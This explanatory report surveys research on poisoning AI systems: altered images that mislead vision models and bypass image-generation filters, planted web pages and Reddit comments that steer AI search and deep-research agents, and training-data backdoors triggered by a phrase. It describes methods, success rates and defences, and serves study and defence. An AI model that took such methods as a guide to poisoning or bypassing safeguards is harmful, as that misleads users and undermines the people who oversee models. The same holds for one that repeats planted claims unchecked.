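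Three of the case studies tested filters meant to stop image generators from producing certain pictures. In one, three generators refused every request to make cartoon versions of explicit photographs, but accepted 70% to 100% once the researchers altered the photographs. The study's headline figure of 22% to 100% combines this range with the one for portraits. In the other two filter tests, the rates were 81% for removing women's clothing and 86% for depicting public figures. Bypassing these filters may cause serious harm, but it doesn't give readers false information, so these results matter less for the spread of false answers.

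The last case study was about shopping. All the models initially recommended a well-known watch over a much cheaper one, but reversed their recommendation after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch.

An altered picture of Donald Trump also led Google's reverse image search, which finds pages related to a picture, to return results about Musk. If a bot searches the web with the picture, the results may therefore only confirm its mistake.

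### What an altered picture could not do

Zhang and colleagues tried to get Grok to confirm a false report that a famous billionaire had died. Grok searched the news, found nothing to corroborate the death, and rejected the report. The researchers argue that even an attacker with complete control over how a model perceives an image would fail in this case if someone else chose the question, because an honest answer about who died today has to fit the news the model can look up.

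The researchers had more success when they also controlled the question. A reader should therefore look at what the user asked as well as the reply, as with Grok's letters of apology. Altered pictures are most dangerous when the bot relies on the picture alone, as it may when identifying a mushroom.

Text in a picture also made the models harder to deceive, because they are good at reading. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a news article, the deception failed on every model. Even when they altered the whole page, asking what the article said led the model to read the headline and identify the right person.

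Long answers can reveal the deception too. In one test, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised them as a famous brand, an error a careful reader would notice. This is less likely on X, where, as Czopek notes, Grok's replies are often under 450 characters.

Some of the alterations leave faint patterns that an attentive person can see, and when the researchers made the alterations much weaker, models almost never named the intended person. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had just answered that the original and altered pictures showed different people, yet all three could pick out the altered one when shown both and asked which had been manipulated. They did not take the tampering into account unless someone asked about it.

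Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as a minimum, because a determined attacker could keep trying until a picture worked. That is reasonable for the kinds of picture they tested, but they chose those by hand, and eight historical photographs are a small sample. They report no real case of such an attack, though they discuss what platforms may need to do if attacks "start appearing in the wild".

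The study covers step 1 of the five-step chain and, in the examples with Grok on X, step 2. It measures the answers a bot gives its readers. The researchers did not test whether a crawler collected any of the replies or whether another AI system later retrieved one. If another system did retrieve one, it might have only the text of the verdict, and its users would then have no picture to check it against.

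The researchers reported the problem to xAI on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They received no response.

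## Claims planted on the live web to test AI search tools

Zhang and colleagues tracked their false verdicts only as far as the bot's reply. Others have tested the later steps by publishing a false claim on the live web and checking whether AI search tools repeat it. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain got AI search tools to repeat a false claim by publishing a single page.

### The hot-dog champion

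Lily Ray, the consultant who planted an invented Google update that January, told Germain that companies all over the internet were influencing AI answers just by publishing blog posts. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes testing this with an article on his own website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a contest that never took place, and he put himself first. The others were either invented or real people who had let him use their names.

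The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Newser credits Claude with resisting the fraud, but Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says it may just have been slower to pick up the claim. If Claude never retrieved the page, the test did not show whether it would have rejected the claim.

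The other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. dev.ua reports that after Germain revised the page, the chatbots eventually seemed to take it more seriously. Such warnings offer little protection if they depend on how a page describes itself.

Futurism explains that Germain's trick works when a chatbot has to search the web for something its training data lacks. The best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism were a data void because nobody had written about them. Gizmodo notes that Google's figures for searches on the topic showed a flat line. By contrast, Germain says, AI is good at explaining Plato's big ideas because a million sources agree on them.

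The void explains why the tools found his page, but not why they repeated its claims without a warning that the only source was one unconfirmed blog post. To measure how often tools give such warnings, Guerra and colleagues set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of responses, and only 26.8% of the planted content that the tools cited or used came with a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

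The same figures show that Germain did better than average. Even with almost no competition, a planted page appeared in less than a third of responses. That rate rose to 42.3% when Guerra and colleagues left out the least visible websites.

Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to copy Germain by publishing an article that put her first, but when someone asked a chatbot (Germain could not remember which), it still named him as champion. He thinks the main reason was that the BBC's article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC's article said it was untrue.

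News coverage may also have helped correct the error. When Gizmodo asked the question after the BBC's story, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT offered a hypothetical ranking of well-known reporters. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's title but dismissed it as false. Google and OpenAI may have intervened, or their tools may have found the articles about the hoax.

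In either case, the correction did not cover similar claims. Germain had planted a second page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the host of a Scientific American interview with him searched for the subject, Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers by name and city. By then the companies had told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

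### What Google changed in May 2026

The BBC returned to the subject that May and found similar tactics in AI answers about medical supplements and retirement finances, according to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). Gizmodo had already repeated one of Germain's earlier examples, in which AI answers falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects". These cases matter more than the hot dog example, but they are harder to interpret because the company behind a promotional page may have been trying to influence AI tools or may have been advertising in the usual way.

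On 15 May Google edited the opening of its spam policy. According to Search Engine Land's comparison, the old version defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google into ranking content highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. Google responded to criticism by saying that the wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026) also concludes that the update introduces no new rules, so it would be wrong to call it a new ban or to assume that Germain's test caused it.

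Google may penalize an offending site as it does other spam, by ranking it lower or removing it from the results. Lowering its rank does little in a data void, where there is nothing better to put above it. Removal would work, but Google first has to notice the page. Many practices the policy describes leave traces that software can look for, such as hidden text, bought links or large numbers of near-identical pages. Germain had published a single ordinary article with none of these traces.

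At the end of May, Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that Google had removed a delay during which its AI answers kept showing content it had penalised. None of this binds OpenAI or any other company with its own search system.

### One concept that spread and two topics that mostly did not

The only failure in Germain's test was that Claude did not repeat the planted claim, and a journalist whose page had no effect would have had less of a story. The study by Liu and colleagues, of Fudan University in China, is more useful here because it reports what did not work. Southern (2026) brought it to the search industry's attention on 19 October in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Southern reports that four English-language tools cited an invented concept within a week, while the other topics were mostly not picked up. That is accurate for the study's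 first round, but the full results are more mixed.

Liu and colleagues tested ten tools. Four serve mainly the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity), and six serve mainly the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). In March 2026 the researchers asked each tool 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. They then tried to open accounts on 22 publishing sites connected with frequently cited sources. A newcomer could register and post on 15 of them with little or moderate difficulty.

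The main experiment followed in April, with 27 articles on three topics across nine publishing sites. Two of the topics, an engineering concept and a keyboard, were invented. The third was a real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the researchers added made-up evidence. They asked all ten tools about each topic every day.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post within a week | Answers that cited a post | Answers that contained a planted detail |
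|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages overstate the posts' influence because, for each topic, they leave out tools that never cited a post on it and count the others only from the day of their first citation. Over the whole week and all ten tools, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% contained a planted detail.

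The gap between the last two columns changes the meaning of Southern's headline. All four English-language tools cited the concept, but only Grok regularly repeated the planted details, in 17 of 32 answers. ChatGPT did so in 2 of 20, Google AI in 2 of 33, and Perplexity in none of 35. These counts could miss some repetition, because some answers may have described the concept without using any of the details. Still, for the three tools other than Grok, the study is much better evidence of step 4 than of step 5.

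The two weaker topics failed in different ways. The posts about AI and programming jobs had to compete with a great deal of existing writing. The keyboard was as fictitious as the concept, so novelty alone was not enough. Questions about what to buy probably led the tools to pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues say they cannot isolate a cause because the topics differed in subject, competition and type of question.

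The tools also differed in ways that are hard to explain. Qwen never cited the concept but cited both other topics on the first day, and DeepSeek cited nothing.

The planted claims were more successful in a second round, for which the researchers invented ten everyday topics, including a bookstore, a television show and a theme park, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or planted detail, though a single answer from one tool was enough to count. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread. On average, 4.9 of the ten tools cited posts about each topic. The posts that did get through had more effect than in the first round. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a planted detail.

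### Where a page appears and how many there are

Liu and colleagues also compared publishing sites, using five little-known travel destinations. For each destination, they published matching articles on two sites, one that AI search tools often cite and one that the tools rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first every time. The best result for a rarely cited site came only after 20 posts. Forty posts about one destination on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

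A difference in existing coverage may explain why Germain needed only one page on his website and one day. The destinations were real places with some coverage, whereas his contest had none. His site may also have had a better standing with search engines than the researchers' blog, though nobody has measured this. The two results suggest that a personal website can be enough when a subject has no other coverage, but may not be when a few other pages exist.

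Citations grew more slowly than the number of articles. The researchers invented six devices and published between one and 20 articles about each on the same site. The device with one article received 24 citations, and the device with 20 received 128, about five times as many. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles. Each device had a different number of articles, so some of the difference may come from the topics. State-linked networks have tried to flood the web on a much larger scale, with disputed results.

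People can buy the posts instead of writing them. The marketing firm the researchers hired charged $14 and delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes. It used accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses, which is one of the few signs that might help a site recognise such a campaign.

### Precautions in the Fudan study

Live tests expose strangers to false material, so precautions matter. Liu and colleagues excluded health advice, finance, politics, emergencies and anything aimed at vulnerable people. They avoided impersonating anyone, deleted their posts within four weeks of each phase, and later asked the tools about the topics again to see what false material remained. They reported their findings to all ten companies, and six acknowledged the report. They are withholding the templates they used to write the posts.

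The precautions had limits. The posts about programmers put an invented statistic into a debate that affects people's careers, and the travel articles made conflicting claims about prices and pollution in real places. The researchers could ask for the 13 purchased posts to be removed but could not delete them, though these posts were about an invented scientific technique that few people would look up.

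### Two politicians and a case of rabies

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes AI summaries above search results, showed users the false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* credits Futurism with the first report and traces the error to a Reddit group that tries to trick AI models.

The group, r/poisonai, began in January and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). It presents itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and AI companies' crawlers, but its members post absurd claims, such as that blue whales are orange. Their favourite is that Vance has died of rabies, and they have written dozens of posts mourning him.

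At least part of their aim is to get AI systems to collect nonsense, both as a protest against AI companies and as a joke among themselves. There is no sign that they meant to mislead DuckDuckGo's users in particular, or expected anyone to believe that the president was dead. Some followers presumably only read the posts.

It is less clear that their posts caused the answer. AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* records that Search Assist cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. It did not cite Reddit. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump. Whoever wrote the WKNA49 article may have taken the idea from r/poisonai, in which case people passed the claim from one site to another before an AI search tool found it. But the group's favourite story was about Vance, whereas the reports of DuckDuckGo's answer led with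 Trump, and nobody has shown how the claim got from one to the other.

OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) states the connection with Reddit as fact, in a summary labelled "AI generated". It also suggests that poisoned training data played a part. Retrieval is much more likely, because the answer cited web pages and gave 7 June as the date of death. That was only weeks before the reports, which is normally too recent for training data. Researchers have since tested Reddit comments directly in a simulation, which avoids this uncertainty about the source.

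The answer is surprising because reporters cover Trump every day, and any recent story would have shown that he was alive. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Grok searched the news before rejecting the false report of a billionaire's death, but Search Assist apparently made no such check. If a user's question mentioned rabies, the search may have favoured the few pages that combined that word with Trump's name, since a narrow question can create a data void even on a heavily covered subject.

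Search engines can also repeat a false claim, despite a mass of competing material, when it appears on a site they already treat as reliable. In August 2026, after someone vandalised the Wikipedia page of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Google falsely reported that he had died, according to OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Google and Wikipedia intervened.

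### How the three cases compare

The table sets Germain's test and the DuckDuckGo case beside the first round of the Fudan study.

| | Hot-dog page | Fudan study, first round | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the claim | Invented contest | Invented concept and keyboard; made-up evidence in a real debate | Invented deaths of two famous men |
| Competing material | None until the BBC's story | None on the concept, much on keyboards and programming jobs | Daily news coverage, but probably little about rabies |
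| Time to appear | Within 24 hours | From 24 hours to more than five days, if at all | Unclear, probably less than three weeks |
| Time to correct | Unclear, but changed when Gizmodo checked | Some citations remained four days after deletion | Unclear |

The evidence for the bottom row is the weakest because only Liu and colleagues measured how long citations lasted after the source pages were deleted, and their results varied by topic. Citations of the posts about programmers had disappeared by the first day after deletion, but Doubao kept citing the deleted posts about the invented concept until the measurements ended.

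No public-facing bot published the claim in any of the three cases. Germain wrote his own page, and people posted the jokes on Reddit, though it is not known who wrote the WKNA49 article. Liu and colleagues drafted their articles with ChatGPT but edited the text and posted it themselves, so a reader would have seen an ordinary article. The cases therefore start at step 3 of the chain.

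## Short comments that changed deep-research reports

In the live-web tests, most of the false claims had their own pages, which a search engine had to find and rank. A comment on an established page avoids that step. If search engines already return a Reddit thread about brunch in Detroit, someone who comments on it may reach everyone who asks an AI search tool where to have brunch there.

Tingwei Zhang, Hal Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University tested this on deep-research agents, AI tools that run many searches and write a long report from what they find. They released their study in May 2026 and added experiments in a later revision.

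### Many questions, the same few pages

The Cornell study found that different questions on a topic often lead the agent to the same few pages that ordinary users can add to. This makes it less of a problem that someone who plants a comment can't know how a stranger will word a question or which searches the agent will run.

The researchers gave three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract, and recorded every page the agents retrieved. Between 17% and 23% of the pages were on eight sites that consist largely of user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. More than half of these were on Reddit. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved some of the same user-written pages for two or more questions, and one page came up for 16 questions.

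For commercial agents, the researchers could see only the sources that the reports cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, and Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract in its answers to 19 questions. OpenAI's agent cited user-generated content only three times in 176 reports, or 0.4% of its citations, though it may have read more such pages without citing them.

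Some of the overlap comes from how the researchers built the question set. They started with 16 questions and had a language model reword each one ten times, so many of the 176 questions are nearly the same. They also picked topics where people value other users' advice and someone could profit from changing that advice. On weight-loss supplements, no agent returned to more than one user-written page.

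The share varies by subject and tool. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,200 answers about Japanese and American politics from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. About 30% of the citations led to sources where anyone can publish after registering, including Reddit, X and personal blogs. But the answers tended to follow these sources less closely than they followed other sources, so the share of citations may overstate their influence.

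### Planting text without posting it

To avoid showing false recommendations to real Reddit users, the Cornell researchers changed the page text on its way to the agent. Their software added a short passage recommending something invented, but only when the agent's own search returned a chosen page. The page on the live web stayed the same.

They measured exposures, citations and mentions. Suppose the passage recommends an invented tearoom and appears in a forum thread about Nether Quell. An exposure means the agent's search returned the thread with the passage in it. A citation means the agent cited the thread, although for Co-STORM the figure appears to count citations in the notes from which it writes its report. A mention means the finished report named the tearoom. Exposure corresponds to step 4 of the five-step chain, and mention roughly to step 5.

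| What the researchers altered | Exposure | Citation | Mention, all runs | Mention, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search extract of one page | 57–76% | 34–61% | 22–37% | 38–51% |
| Search extracts of three pages | 66–88% | 53–66% | 33–46% | 42–62% |
| Search extracts from one section of a site | 67–90% | 40–73% | 20–51% | 23–61% |
| Full text of three Reddit threads | 36–76% | 36–47% | 18–31% | 30–53% |
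| Search extracts in the supplement test | 22% | 21% | 10% | 46% |

The first four rows give the range across the three open-source agents, and the last row covers Co-STORM alone. A search extract is the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. The researchers added about 13 words to an extract and about 130 words to the end of a full thread.

The supplement test shows how misleading the last column can be on its own. The researchers asked 460 questions based on Reddit posts about medical supplements, most of which have little formal evidence behind them, and planted a recommendation for a substance that does not exist. Co-STORM found the recommendation in 99 runs and mentioned the substance in 46 of them. That is 46% of the exposed runs but only 10% of all runs. Someone asking a question faces the 10% risk, which is still worrying for advice about supplements.

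The study's summary gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports in which agents cited the planted text, but in the detailed results those figures are the mention rates for exposed runs.

The type of recommendation also mattered. When exposed, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance firm in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. The researchers suspect that the firm blended into an ordinary discussion, while the models were more cautious about an unknown currency. The agents' design mattered too. OmniThink was usually the hardest to influence; it kept only the passages most relevant to its report, whereas Co-STORM took in every extract it retrieved.

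The simulation assumes that a real comment would survive the site's moderators and that the search engine would index it. The tests with short extracts also assume that the search engine would extract its 25 words from that comment, although a typical thread in the study had about 1,000 words. The test with full threads does not need this last assumption, so its result of 18% to 31% is more convincing.

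All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers did not attack the commercial agents, because they could not intercept those agents' searches and refused to post false text online. The evidence therefore does not fully support 404 Media's headline, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, especially for OpenAI's agent, which hardly ever cited such pages.

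None of the planted text was a bot's public reply. If somebody pasted a chatbot's answer into a Reddit comment, an agent would probably treat it like any other comment. The eight sites did not include X, where Grok replies. Quora, whose bot said that eggs can melt, was one of five sites that together supplied less than 9% of the user-generated pages the agents retrieved.

### Three defences and what they cost

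The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. When the researchers blocked the eight sites for Co-STORM, it could no longer retrieve the altered pages. It did not look for replacements, so it read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The reports' average score, as graded by a language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

That is a very small loss, but the researchers warn that such grades mostly reflect how well a model writes. The grades may not drop when a report leaves out first-hand experience, which people often want when they ask about restaurants or a company's cancellation process. Blocking also misses any editable site that isn't on the list.

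Another defence is to have a language model check each passage before the agent uses it. Checking only user-generated content would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking everything would increase it by 33% to 61%. The study reports these increases but not how many planted passages the check would catch.

The researchers tested three methods that need less computation and look for unnatural text, but these were only modestly better than chance at telling planted passages from real comments. The planted text read more smoothly than the real comments, so a filter that removes odd-sounding text would have thrown out real comments and kept the false ones.

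The last defence is to check the finished report. The researchers compared each altered report with a normal one on the same question and found that these pairs were more alike than pairs of normal reports on the same topic. They concluded that such a check would not work. But the comparison favours the altered reports, because the normal pairs answered differently worded questions, and a fairer baseline would be two normal reports on exactly the same question. The method also measures only resemblance, and checking whether a recommended business exists might work better.

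### From closed collections to the open web

Earlier research on retrieval poisoning assumed that attackers had much more access. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents, and assumed that an attacker could add documents to it. With five planted texts for each question, the systems gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. In one collection of nearly 2.7 million texts, the rate was 97%.

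Zou and colleagues also set out two conditions for success. The system must retrieve the planted text, and the text must lead the model to the false answer. The Cornell researchers measured nearly the same two things, which they called exposure and mention. On the open web, the first condition is much harder to meet.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Yet in the Cornell tests the planted text was never more than about 4% of what an agent retrieved. The type of question probably explains the difference. One example question in *PoisonedRAG* is who runs OpenAI, which has one right answer, so a false text has to outweigh the true ones. A question about good places for brunch has many acceptable answers, so an invented café can be added without contradicting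 any of them.

### Newer models and conflicting results

Several laboratory studies in 2026 tested newer models on recommendations. Some of the studies cite a Chinese television investigation from that March, in which chatbots recommended a nonexistent fitness tracker after fake reviews of it appeared online.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, put false pages among the search results of 13 models and asked them about health, money, law and computing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the pages promoted, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases, the highest rate. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found the opposite order for these two models. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of the 12 they tested, recommending a fake product in 13.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49.8%.

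The set-ups differed in ways that could account for this. Chen and colleagues let the models search again, but Luo and Chen gave them a fixed set of ten pages. Luo and Chen also replaced real brands with fake ones in the top three pages, which removed some genuine alternatives. They tested everyday purchases, and the results varied widely by type of purchase. Claude recommended something fake in all 15 dining cases, but in only three of the 15 about phones and computers. Neither study isolates the cause, so a single score is a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere.

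In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models under conditions closer to how deep-research agents work. The models could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open from about 72,000 real pages and 770 planted ones. Once exposed to planted pages, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended a fake brand in 30% to 52% of cases and GPT-5.6 in 33% to 48%, depending on how those pages presented the brand.

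An instruction to treat sources cautiously lowered Claude's range to 17–33% but hardly changed GPT-5.6's. It made the answers of all ten models less useful and increased the text they processed by an average of 24.5%. In Luo and Chen's experiment, a similar instruction instead raised the rate for commercial models by an average of 24 percentage points.

Comparing several sources does not solve the problem either. Bi and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising planted evidence when it came with apparent support, such as ratings, certificates and user feedback. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes cross-checking as the most natural defence, and says it has become a target for that reason. This fits Lily Ray's suspicion that AI search tools treat repetition as agreement.

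In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied false conclusions instead of products. When they added one false document to the material that open-source agents could retrieve, an average of 54.7% of the reports adopted its conclusion, compared with none without the document. When asked directly, the language models behind these agents had all labelled the same documents as misleading. The ETH Zurich researchers saw something similar with altered pictures. Models could identify the pictures when asked but did not otherwise flag them.

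Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, one of the commercial agents that the Cornell team could not attack. They supplied the false documents as local files, which Gemini may give more weight than web pages. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions, 28% when they were written as social media posts, and 8% when they came from low-authority sources. Forum comments and bot replies are more like the social media posts and low-authority sources than the papers.

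### What Reddit's moderators have seen

The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, say companies are already trying this. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports their complaint that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were flooding the forum with posts meant for chatbots to collect. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some companies sell them as unapproved drugs.

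The moderators stopped accepting new stand-alone posts on both subjects, a rule they announced in late May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* adds that discussion could continue in weekly threads. The Cornell study came out the same month, but the moderators blamed the companies, not the researchers.

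One moderator told 404 Media about a post in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol, included screenshots from an app, and later added a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots to comment on it. This is evidence of covert advertising, but weaker evidence of an attempt to influence AI tools, since the post would also promote the app to people. Nobody has reported that an AI search tool repeated it.

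Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and that it will ask for proof that a person runs an account when it suspects the account is automated. That may catch bots, but people can also write false recommendations. Tingwei Zhang pointed out that planted comments are hard to tell from sincere ones, and that moderators can hardly forbid praise for a restaurant just because it might mislead a language model.

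Volunteers can miss even much longer falsehoods. The Cornell researchers cite a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undetected for more than a decade.

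## From web comments to training data

The Cornell researchers tested what happens when an AI agent reads a comment while answering a question. A developer may also collect the comment and train a model on it, which takes months, whereas retrieval can take hours. Researchers showed some years ago that outsiders could get text into training data, and then that such text could change a model. The first estimate of how many planted comments would survive the steps in between came from a study in July 2026.

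### From picture datasets to 250 documents

Most early research on training-data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the dataset and then measured the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and concluded that an attacker could alter all ten of the datasets they examined.

Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and everyone who trains a model on one downloads the material separately. If the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, somebody else can buy the name and put up different content. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures. Other datasets include periodic copies of Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do preserves it.

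The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, six of which now let users check that a downloaded file matches the original.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a little planted text still affects a model after developers turn it into a chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted, then tuned them on example answers and human preferences, as developers do. The planted text was meant to make each model do one of four things: produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, comply with harmful requests, or favour a particular product or false claim. All of these effects except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived the tuning. The gibberish effect survived even when only 0.001% of the data was planted.

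Even 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data, so larger models were not harder to poison even though they were trained on more data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

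Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller experiment with a phrase that made a model switch from English to German. When they continued training the model on clean text, the phrase's effect slowly weakened.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that these studies measured only what chatbots write and asks whether planted text can also make an AI agent take an action.

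### A trigger phrase is different from a false belief

The figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors, which are hidden responses that a model gives only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a developer who runs the usual tests may notice nothing. Ordinary users are unlikely to type the trigger.

Someone who wants strangers to hear about the Nether Quell spoon race needs the model to mention it without any trigger, because people will ask about the village in their own words. Researchers call this belief manipulation, where "belief" means which of two answers the model rates as more likely. Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested it with 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. One of their tuned models answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California, and gave wrong areas for both states.

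A false belief is probably harder to plant than a trigger because other documents contradict it. If a trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, the planted documents are the only evidence of what should follow it, whereas a false claim about the size of Texas conflicts with every atlas and encyclopedia in the dataset. By that reasoning, a race in an invented village would be more like a trigger, since no other page contradicts it. However, these studies tested comparisons between well-known things, not invented facts on subjects nobody had written about.

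A false belief is also harder to hide, because it can affect everyone who asks about the subject, and any of them may notice the mistake and report it.

It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 250 web pages about the spoon race would make a chatbot repeat the story.

### The odds that a comment reaches the training data

The July 2026 study came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined the comment sections under articles and blog posts, where outsiders can add text to a page they don't own. To estimate the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set, they multiplied three probabilities:

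P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose someone wants to describe the spoon race under a travel blogger's article. The page must have a comment section, and a crawler must copy the page. The software that strips out menus and other clutter must then leave the comment in. Finally, the page must pass the filters developers use to discard repetitive, foreign-language or low-quality text.

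Graf and colleagues looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. They replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with planted ones averaging about 38 words. They then processed the copies with the tools the Allen Institute used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments.

The filters removed most of the remaining pages. General rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, the English-language filters let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of what was left. Together that makes 5.5%, and the whole sum is:

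0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is about one page in 750. The researchers' introduction gives the figure as 0.15% without explaining the difference, but their measurements support 0.13%.

Most pages drop out at the start because they have no comments. A comment already on a crawled page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training set. The filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment under a good article is usually kept or removed along with the article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and the researchers did not consider the difference from 5.5% significant.

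The paper compares its 0.13% estimate for comments with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. On this comparison, comments offer access to about twice as much of the data as all of Wikipedia does. But the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished dataset, whereas the estimate for comments is a share of crawled pages before filtering.

Planted comments would reach 0.13% only if somebody posted on every page that accepts them. A monthly Common Crawl snapshot has two to three billion pages, so that would take roughly 70 to 100 million comments. Nobody could alter all of Wikipedia either, but Yiming Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of the English edition into a snapshot.

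The 3.4% is also high, because it includes every page with comments, even those where moderators delete spam or only members can post. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%. That may be too low, since people can open accounts, but it still includes pages where moderators delete spam.

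The researchers simulated the insertion because posting false comments on real websites could have harmed their users. They did not measure how many comments a real site would block or delete. They also tested only one set of filters, and the large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which may give quite different results.

Advertisements did not work as a route into training data. Advertisers also put material on other people's pages, so the researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, but they found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before the page's scripts fetch any advertisements. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents their crawler could not read. The crawler captured some text from advertising slots, but none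 of it came from advertisers.

### What planted comments did to small models

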